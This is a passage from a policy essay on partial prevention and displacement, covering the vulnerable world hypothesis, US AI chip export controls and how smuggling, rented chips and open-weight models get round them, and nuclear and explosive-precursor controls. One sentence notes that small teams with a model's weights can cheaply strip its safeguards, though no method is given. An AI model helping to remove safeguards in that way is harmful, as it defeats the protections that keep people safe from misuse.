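| 2% | 87% | almost certain | almost certain | 6 months |
| 0.8% (after the cut) | 55% | almost certain | almost certain | 15 months |
| 0.02% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% | 50 years |
| 0.008% (after the cut) | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 125 years |

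Partial prevention removes most of a small risk but only delays a large one. The size of a risk depends on how long it lasts as well as how likely it is each year. A century at 0.02% a year is about as dangerous as a single year at 2%, so a measure that works very well in its first decade may still leave disaster more likely than not in the long run.

A good record is also weak evidence that such a measure is working. In the second row of the table, 45% of years would pass without a disaster, and an official could easily mistake one of these years for success.

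To lower the yearly chance from 87% to 1%, the measure would have to cut each actor's chance by 99.5%. Steering locks worked similarly, in that the last few per cent of coverage caused most of the difficulty for thieves. What blocked actors do instead still matters. If they switch to something terrible but reversible, the displacement is benign in the most important sense, and even a high *D* would only slightly weaken the case for the measure.

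### Shared routes and determined actors

The calculation assumes that the actors succeed or fail independently, but they may all depend on the same supplier, the same missing piece of knowledge or the same weakness in a defence. Suppose all 100 need a route that opens in one year out of ten, and each has a 20% chance of success when the route is open. Each actor's overall chance is still 2% a year, but nobody can succeed in nine years out of ten, so the yearly chance of disaster is 10% instead of 87%.

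When actors share a route, making it less likely to open can also prevent more than reducing each actor's chance of success. In this example, suppose a measure cuts each actor's chance when the route is open by 60%, from 20% to 8%. With 100 actors trying, somebody is still nearly certain to succeed, so the yearly chance of at least one success stays at about 10%. A measure that makes the route 60% less likely to open cuts that yearly chance to 4%. This is the statistical argument for guarding a choke point, an input that every known route needs and few suppliers provide, before trying to discourage the people who might use it.

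Sharing can also work against the defender. When one actor publishes a method, other actors' chances of success are no longer independent and can all rise at once. Similarly, one skilled burglar's trick could spread to hundreds of unskilled burglars.

The calculation also assumes that all the actors are equally dangerous. Suppose five of them have a 30% chance of success each and the other 95 have a 0.5% chance each, which gives nearly the same average. The chance of at least one success is about 90%. A measure that stops all 95 of the weaker actors and none of the five turns away 95% of the people trying, but only lowers that chance to 83%. Casual offenders are usually the easiest to put off, so this is a likely way for a measure to fail even though it stops most people.

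### What delay is worth

The value of a nine-month delay depends on what happens during it. Suppose a defence, such as a vaccine, will end the danger in exactly one year. The measure raises the chance of reaching that day safely from 13% to 45%. If the defence is five years away, the same measure raises the chance from almost nothing to about 2%.

In this model, a 60% cut in the danger has the same effect as a 60% cut in the time the defence takes. Finishing the defence in a little under five months instead of a year would also give a 45% chance that no attack succeeds first, and doing both would raise it to about 73%. Governments therefore shouldn't judge a denial measure separately from the defence it allows time to build.

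Bostrom made a similar point against scientists who argue that if they don't develop a dangerous technology, somebody else will. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology poses a significant risk every month until defences are ready. In the first row of the table, each month carries about a 15% chance of disaster. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. He also noted that a new technology may at first need specialist skills and equipment, so closer screening of laboratory staff could reduce the risk for the first few years.

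Delay is worth less if the number of capable actors is growing. If that number doubles every year, the growth will undo a 60% cut in about sixteen months. Bernardi and colleagues expect something like this for AI, because falling costs let more developers build systems with a given capability, which makes limiting capabilities less feasible. They want societies to adapt as well, by making harmful uses harder or costlier, defending against those that happen, and remedying the damage. An irreversible harm by definition mostly can't be remedied, so societies have to rely more on the first two.

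If no defence is possible, delay can't lead to safety, but it still has some value because it gives people extra months to live. Bostrom observed that many would prefer an unavoidable disaster to come later. But denying access to a useful technology also postpones its benefits. Delay is also worth much less if governments treat the quiet period as proof that the danger has passed, or if the danger copies itself and has already escaped.

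### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If partial denial only delays a large risk, one response is to aim for near-complete prevention. Bostrom's argument for this starts with a thought experiment in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom thought this was luck, since nobody knew it before doing the physics.

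The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely by default. Bostrom defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. "By default" means in a world like the present one, where states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

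Bostrom considered several partial measures and found each limited. Restricting materials works well for some threats, but not when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction lowers the risk less than one might expect, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. He estimated that halving the number of people with this aim would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%.

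A simple calculation shows where such figures come from. Suppose 1,000 people would use the technology, and that this is enough to cause devastation. The number required is then between 1 and 1,000. Suppose also that it is evenly distributed on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. Cutting the number of willing people to 500 prevents devastation only if more than 500 are required, which has a probability of about 10%. If a million people were willing, halving their number would reduce the probability of devastation by only about 5%.

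Bostrom concluded that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need extremely effective preventive policing, in which the state notices and stops anyone who begins to prepare an attack. His example was a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimated that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Because such a system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, he argued that it may have to exist before anyone knows it is needed, though it could stay mostly unused until then.

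If one attack from anywhere could kill billions, every state would have to take part in prevention. Full participation is hard to achieve, just as disaster is hard to avoid, because a single failure is enough. If 100 states each have an independent 98% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 13%. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can spoil what the rest have agreed. Bostrom proposed stronger global governance that could force a defector to comply.

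Surveillance would also need to be extremely accurate. With 8,000 potential attackers among 8 billion people, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each attacker. Bostrom thought the public might accept this ratio, even if those flagged were imprisoned, after a few cities had been destroyed. But if the system missed only 1% of the attackers, 80 would remain, which is too many if any one of them could do irreversible damage.

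Some critics doubt that the danger is this great. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online critique, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether technological development must continue. The first point is fair, since fewer willing people means a smaller *N*, but the formula shows why *N* has to be very small. Bostrom had already argued against the second, saying that stopping all invention would be unrealistic and ruinous, though he favoured abandoning particular lines of research. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and warned against relying too much on governance.

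More seriously, surveillance could itself cause an irreversible disaster. Bostrom acknowledged that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. If a system like the Panopticon had a 1% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, the chance over a century would be 63%. He suggested requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. He also thought that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the yearly chance would be low enough, and he did not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

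### Burdens on people who would never offend

Ordinary situational prevention raises milder versions of the same worries. *Ethical and Social Perspectives on Situational Crime Prevention* (2000), edited by Andrew von Hirsch, David Garland and Alison Wakefield, took up the ethics of these measures because most of the debate had been about whether they work. In *Crime Prevention by Exclusion* (2025), Holmen, Petersen and Ryberg wrote that focused ethical discussion was still missing.

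One objection is that a shopping centre that bans people because they fit a profile restricts them for something they haven't done and may never do, as if they couldn't choose to obey the law. Defenders reply that a fence on a motorway bridge also rests on a prediction that somebody will otherwise throw rocks at the traffic, and hardly anyone thinks the fence wrongs the people who cross. The comparison supports the fence more than the ban, because people can still use a fenced bridge, while a banned person loses all access to the shopping centre.

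Exclusion can also affect people who already have little. Johnstone (2017), in *Penalising Presence in Public Space*, examined policies for removing "difficult" and "undesirable" people from public places and concluded that their regressive and marginalising consequences overshadowed any benign intentions. Displacement makes the unfairness worse when, for instance, a gated community diverts burglars to a poorer district nearby. Holmen and colleagues ask whether exclusion has any value if it merely displaces crime. It may still help the people inside the gate when the crime is local, but it has no value against an act that would devastate the whole world, because moving the attacker to another country protects nobody.

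A measure that applies to everyone singles no one out, which is the usual defence of searching every airline passenger. But it also inconveniences millions of people who would never have offended, and critics argue that it weakens trust by treating all of them as suspects. Such measures can also deprive people of benefits. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of restricting what an AI system can tell people about virology, which might hinder a bioterrorist but also students and scientists working to combat disease.

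Some philosophers also object that if technology makes wrongdoing impossible, people lose the chance to do right because it is right. This objection has some force against a society that automates every rule, but much less against preventing a handful of catastrophic acts. People would still face moral choices every day, and the lives at stake matter far more than the chance to refrain from killing billions.

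The scale of the harm can therefore justify a heavier burden than a bus company could ask of its passengers, but only if the measure reduces the chance of that harm and no narrower measure would work nearly as well. Bostrom suggested starting with limited steps, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment and running background checks on staff in certain laboratories. These checks at least fall on people who chose the work, unlike a requirement to wear a camera round one's neck for life.

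## Denying access to computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A government can do little to stop a developer from reading published research or hiring engineers, but it may be able to stop the developer from getting chips, which customs officers can seize and auditors can count.

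Developers also need chips in bulk, which should make the chips hard to hide. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, even though running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts and Thailand's data centres had only a few hundred megawatts altogether. Chips are easy to count, but the people best placed to count them are often the sellers. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for, and nobody stopped the sale.

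In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made an early case for controlling chips. Bernardi and colleagues cite the same work for one limit of such control, that governments would find it difficult and undesirable to oversee ever-smaller developers. Since then, the United States has tightened its controls, loosened them and tightened them again.

### The law and the trade in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports of advanced chips need a licence and who gets one. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has expanded its controls intermittently since October 2022. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Four months later, under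 a new president, BIS said it would not enforce the rule.

BIS then relaxed its policy on China itself. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence to send China a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced that presumption with a review of each application. The exporter could send China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to US customers. The buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

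Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China under this policy. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Chinese regulators withheld approval for large imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. Grunewald estimates only about 40,000 reached the mainland. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that its new chair said national security was changing the company's market.

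Two days later, a new BIS rule on remote chip rental took effect. It also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

These controls depend mainly on where a company is headquartered or where the chips are going, and much less on how anyone plans to use the chips. They can slow a Chinese firm that only wants to sell a chatbot, but they do nothing about a reckless developer in California.

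### Five ways round a shortage

A Chinese firm that rents foreign chips lawfully is no offender, but displacement works in much the same way for it. A developer that can't buy the chips it wants can

- have somebody else buy them in a third country and bring them in (place);
- rent chips that stay abroad (method);
- buy from a maker outside the controls (target);
- train the same model with less computing power (method again);
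- give up training and use a model that someone else has published (a different act altogether).

Offender replacement matters too, mostly among the middlemen, since a buyer who loses one supplier can look for another.

### Smuggling through third countries

The research group Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip can count as more than one. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Including undetected smuggling, the median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million from legal purchases and domestic production, so the smuggled share could be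 anything from a fifth to well over half.

Other estimates differ at least as much. A year earlier, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China, but it has not explained how it reached that figure. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the estimate to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips.

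The sums in court cases are smaller and easy to misread. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* points out that the $2.5 billion in the largest American prosecution is what an intermediary spent on servers over two years. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025. In another case, announced in October 2026, they allege illegal shipments worth more than $300 million. The defendants in both cases are presumed innocent.

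Trade records provide a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' records often disagree for innocent reasons, for instance when one omits goods in transit. Juniewicz also made Epoch AI's estimate, so the check does not come from an independent researcher, although the trade data is separate evidence.

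These figures count the chips that got through, not the ones the controls stopped, so none of them is a displacement rate. To calculate *D*, we would need to know how much computing power Chinese firms would have had without controls. Suppose it was 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Excluding smuggled chips, they had 1.2 million, so the controls left them 2.8 million short, and the median estimate of smuggling made up 24% of that. If it was 2.5 million instead, smuggling made up 51% of the shortfall. Even with only these two guesses about demand, *D* ranges from 0.1 to more than 1 across Epoch AI's whole interval. This also leaves out the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to be legal for China, many of which were substitutes too.

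Some American lawmakers want to use the chips themselves to help enforce the controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking, and attributes the persistence of smuggling partly to BIS's limited resources. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the research institute IAPS, favours timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. IAPS thought that this could be done fairly cheaply and with software alone.

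The test can show that a chip is near Singapore, but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in a Singapore server might be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. The checks still have some use against smuggling, which requires moving the chip. But if the checks worked perfectly, a Chinese developer's obvious next step would be to leave the chip in Singapore and rent it.

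### Renting chips abroad

This had already happened on a large scale. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as BIS tightened its controls, demand for the best American chips fell sharply in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres rented the computing power back to Chinese firms. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers. Criminologists would call a similar pattern around a police patrol spatial displacement, though some of those chips must have served local customers.

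The best-documented supplier is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, more than three times the number he thinks mainland China has received under the new licences. Nvidia audited the company and couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

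Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and the higher one is several times China's own stock. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

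BIS (2026) said the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop people getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to firms based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for chips. A chip has to score below 21,000 to qualify for the more lenient January policy, so the limit is equivalent to about 570 chips at the top of that range. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule had let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

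The rule also makes suppliers and data centres check their customers. A supplier must ask who the data centre's customers are, and BIS will treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for restricted customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also applies when somebody else rents the chips to train a model for such a customer. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

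BIS clearly expects displacement. It now requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned, and it has said that it may add other countries. This part of the rule is weak because the activity can move to countries that aren't listed. The control on data centres has much better coverage, at least on paper, because it applies worldwide.

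The legal basis for banning rentals to Chinese firms is less secure. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was a service and fell outside its rules. It now maintains that renting to Chinese firms has been illegal since 2023, although some companies did so openly. WilmerHale points out that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and Congress has not passed it. If a court rules that BIS lacks the power to ban these rentals, the largest legal route to computing power could reopen.

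### Chips from another maker

Domestic production is the substitute that the United States can't block by restricting its own chip exports, although it also restricts the equipment for making chips. So far, Chinese chips are a poor substitute. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The estimate for the United States is 6.89 million, 43 to 111 times as many. Hudson also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027.

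Chinese developers have preferred American chips when they could get them. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Nvidia chips sold even though the company had weakened most of them to comply with US export rules.

In Cornish and Clarke's terms, the next-best option is much worse, which should lead many blocked buyers to go without. But unlike a joyrider who finds cars harder to steal, a government can improve its next-best option by building its own chip factories.

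### Doing more with less

The fourth route requires no chips beyond those a developer already has. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Bernardi and colleagues note that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that, which works out at a 3.2-fold fall in cost each year. The figure is Mosaic's own claim, and some of the saving came from cheaper hardware. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required.

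Any rule with a fixed computing threshold becomes less effective as the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training had used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold triggers legal duties and doesn't restrict access to chips, but a licensing rule could use the same kind of threshold.

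Suppose that a dangerous capability currently takes ten times as much computing power as an unlicensed developer may use. If the amount required falls by a factor of *r* each year, the margin lasts

*t* = log 10 / log *r*

years. Published estimates of *r* range from about 3 to about 60, which makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts | Delay from halving a developer's computing power |
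|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5 months |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3 months |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2 months |

The last column applies the same formula to a developer who can get only half the chips it wants and has to wait for better methods to make up the difference. The calculation holds the developer's stock of chips constant. If the stock doubles every year while requirements fall sixfold, the developer gains by a factor of 12 a year, and a tenfold shortage lasts about eleven months instead of fifteen. But a better method helps a blocked developer only after someone publishes or leaks it, or the developer works it out independently, so the table could understate the delay if the leading companies keep their methods secret.

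A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up. At a sixfold annual fall, it would have to cut the limit to a thirty-sixth of its original level within two years and license many more developers each time. Bernardi and colleagues warn that such a rule might someday cover individual citizens. They think controls based on relative performance, which apply only to whoever is ahead, may stay feasible for longer.

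Whether a relative lead is enough depends on the danger. For a government worried about a rival's army, a two-year lead could be very valuable even if the rival improves every month. If the worry is that someone will use a model to help make a pathogen, it hardly matters that better models exist by the time he gets one.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Running it for one user takes far fewer chips than training it did, so restricting access to chips no longer blocks people who want to use it on a small scale. A small group planning a single attack may not need many chips, although a company with millions of customers still does. Bernardi and colleagues add that small teams with access to the weights can cheaply remove some of a model's safeguards.

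Developers can also lose control of weights they meant to restrict. Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week someone had posted it publicly online. A government can't recall a file once thousands of people have copied it, although it can sometimes seize a smuggled server.

One route around the controls can also create another. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, these developers got round the controls and then released the resulting models for anyone to use.

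A control delays access to a capability only for as long as the quickest way around it takes. Suppose gains in efficiency would take fifteen months to bring a capability under a computing threshold, but the best published models trail the best private ones by six months. Someone willing to download a model would wait only six months. Tightening the threshold wouldn't lengthen that wait unless it also slowed the developers who publish their models.

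### A delay that works, or a spur

Supporters of the controls can accept all of this and still think them worthwhile. Middlemen charge for smuggling chips and may be arrested, access to rented chips can be cut off, and Huawei can't make enough chips of its own. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the rule on renting "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in seeing the rule withdrawn and might exaggerate, but a company would be unlikely to complain about a control that made no difference to it. On this view, the controls gain time even though some people evade them, and that time is valuable if people use it to build defences.

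Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that adaptation, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent choke point, and that people will get round any single point of control. It still regards export controls as a key tool and recommends that governments combine them with others. Its argument does not imply that the controls have failed, since a choke point can be useful without being permanent.

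The stronger sceptical view is that the controls spur China to develop its own chips. By making American chips scarce and their supply unreliable, they give Chinese firms a reason to buy from Huawei, and the revenue pays for better Huawei chips. As with opioids, a shortage rewards whoever can supply a substitute. A control might delay China for a few years but leave it with a chip industry that American rules can't reach. From the American point of view, that would be malign displacement.

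Allowing sales of the H200 is the nearest thing to a test of whether scarcity was driving the search for substitutes, because if it was, the sales should have weakened that search. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) concluded that the sales help Chinese firms to train advanced models in the short term but do not appear to be altering China's push to make its own chips. The 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong also suggest that this push continues, because a government that only wanted more computing power would have let them in.

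Both sides can explain this. A supporter of controls can say that China was always going to build its own industry, so selling it chips in the meantime only helps it. A sceptic can answer that Beijing learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that one relaxation, which a later president could reverse, was never going to change that. The sceptic might add that the events of November 2026 proved Beijing right.

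### What would tell them apart

Grey-market prices would help show whether the controls are working. If a banned chip costs three times as much in Shenzhen as in Seattle, the controls are making computing power much harder to get, however many chips are smuggled. If the premium is 10%, displacement is probably close to complete. A premium that shrank while enforcement stayed the same would suggest that substitutes were catching up.

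Researchers would also need to know how much computing power Chinese firms rent. The new rule requires data centres and their suppliers to collect information about restricted customers, so BIS may soon be able to narrow the range of 670,000 to 9 million. With a series of such figures, researchers could see whether smuggling rises when renting falls.

Testing whether export controls spur China's chip industry would require comparing Huawei's output and investment with what they would have been without the controls. China's chip policy predates the controls, so growth alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be growth that sped up after each tightening and slowed after each relaxation, especially in products that compete directly with the banned ones. The gap in months between the best Chinese and American AI models would show whether the controls affected the models too. If the controls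 only delay China, the gap should widen and stay wide for as long as the chip shortage lasts. If they mainly spur domestic production, the gap should widen at first and then close as Chinese chips improve, perhaps several years later.

The timing of recent events makes such comparisons difficult. Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in the same week that the rule on renting took effect, while Chinese regulators were holding back imports for their own reasons, so a fall in Chinese computing power in early 2027 could have any of three causes. One later date is specific to the rule, because data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

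## Denying access to dangerous materials

Nobody has found a way to build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas an AI developer who is short of chips may find a training method that needs fewer of them. Most dangerous materials are harder to restrict than enriched uranium or plutonium. Ordinary shops sell chemicals that people have turned into explosives, and biologists order custom DNA online.

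In earlier cases, denial worked better when the next-best substitute was poor and when the rule reached nearly all of a small number of suppliers. The three materials compare like this:

| | Fissile material | Explosive precursors | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every known route need it? | Yes | No single chemical is essential | No |
| Nearest substitute | None for a nuclear explosion | Another chemical, or another weapon | Biological material that already exists |
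| Suppliers | A few governments and closely watched firms | Thousands of shops and websites | Many firms, plus machines inside laboratories |
| Coverage of the rules | Most states, with important exceptions | Broad in the EU, patchy in the United States | Compulsory for some buyers only |

### Fissile material

A nuclear bomb depends on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Very few kinds of atom can sustain the reaction fast enough to explode. One is uranium-235, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, so a weapons programme needs an enrichment plant to raise the share. Another is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature and has to come from a reactor. A hydrogen bomb needs the same materials, because a fission bomb sets it off. A few other isotopes would work in principle, but they also come from reactors.

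Governments control these materials partly through safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The members that make this promise declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts, take measurements and install seals and cameras. Inspectors can't stop a government from taking material out of a store, but they can make it likely that other governments will find out in time to respond. Safeguards therefore work more by raising the risk of detection than by increasing the effort required.

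Nuclear safeguards are widespread but uneven. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's findings for 2025, reports that the agency applied safeguards in 190 states but could conclude in only 75 that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. In another 63, it could confirm this only for declared material because it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards only on particular sites and materials. North Korea allows no inspections.

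Exporters also restrict equipment, because a government might build a secret plant. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to sell listed nuclear items without safeguards. In 1992 they added controls on equipment that also has civilian uses.

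### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round these controls for almost thirty years. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, where he saw designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon ran its enrichment programme. No exporter would have sold Pakistan a complete plant, so his buyers sought parts and machine tools from European firms, since governments controlled these items much less strictly. When one supplier dropped out, they looked for another. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

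By then Khan was also selling centrifuge technology, which his associates supplied to Iran from the late 1980s and later to North Korea and Libya. Much of the work moved out of Europe. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and traders in Dubai handled shipments. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or had strict export controls at the time. This was displacement by place and by method, and it went where controls were weakest.

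The network collapsed after October 2003, when the American and British governments had a ship diverted to Italy as it carried Malaysian-made parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of such items. It was meant to close the gap Khan had used, but many governments have been slow to carry it out.

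Having to buy through Khan's network delayed his customers considerably, although the case is usually described as a failure of denial. Libya started buying centrifuges in about 1997 and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up six years later. Iran obtained its first designs in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Some of that delay had other causes, including a period when Iran suspended the work under diplomatic pressure. North Korea's first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor, so its case provides little evidence about whether export controls on centrifuges worked.

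Denying nuclear materials to governments has delayed weapons programs and, in Libya's case, may have prevented one. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Denial doesn't explain the whole difference. Germany and Japan could have overcome any shortage of material, but they had American protection and political reasons not to build nuclear weapons.

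### What the incident figures count

A terrorist group has fewer ways to get fissile material than a government does. It can't realistically build an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal the material, buy it or get it from a sympathetic state. As far as is publicly known, no group has ever obtained enough for a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo looked into nuclear weapons, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used sarin, a nerve gas. The attack killed 13 people and was far less destructive than a nuclear explosion would have been. It isn't clear evidence of displacement, because the cult was working on several weapons at once.

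The IAEA counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 359 of these, or nearly 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Another 68% probably were not, and the intent was unknown in 24%. Most of the incidents involve things like industrial gauges and contaminated scrap, which nobody could turn into a nuclear weapon, although some radioactive sources could contaminate a city street.

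The yearly figures need the same care. The IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents in 2024, three of them probably linked to trafficking or malicious use. The total rose about 60% in 2025, to 236. But Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية* (2026) reports that experts attributed the rise to governments submitting older cases to make their records more complete. As with chip smuggling, the count excludes undetected incidents.

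Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. Almost 55% happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. Thieves may have turned to lorries because guarded buildings had become too difficult, but the share could also rise without any displacement. If there were 55 thefts in transit and 45 from buildings, and better locks then halved the thefts from buildings, the transport share would reach 71% with no extra thefts on the road. Telling these explanations apart would require yearly counts of thefts in transit and from buildings, adjusted for how much material was moving.

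### Explosive precursors

An explosive precursor is a chemical that someone can use to make an explosive. Most precursors have everyday uses on farms, in workshops or at home, so a government can't lock them all away as it can plutonium.

The European Union's main rule is Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021. It bans sales of certain chemicals to the general public above set concentrations, unless the buyer's country issues licences and the buyer has one. Farmers and businesses can still buy them but must show what they need them for. Sellers must report suspicious orders, thefts and large losses within 24 hours, both for these chemicals and for a second group that stays on open sale. These duties extend to online marketplaces. An earlier regulation, in force from 2014, let some countries simply register buyers, so the strictness of the rules varied between countries.

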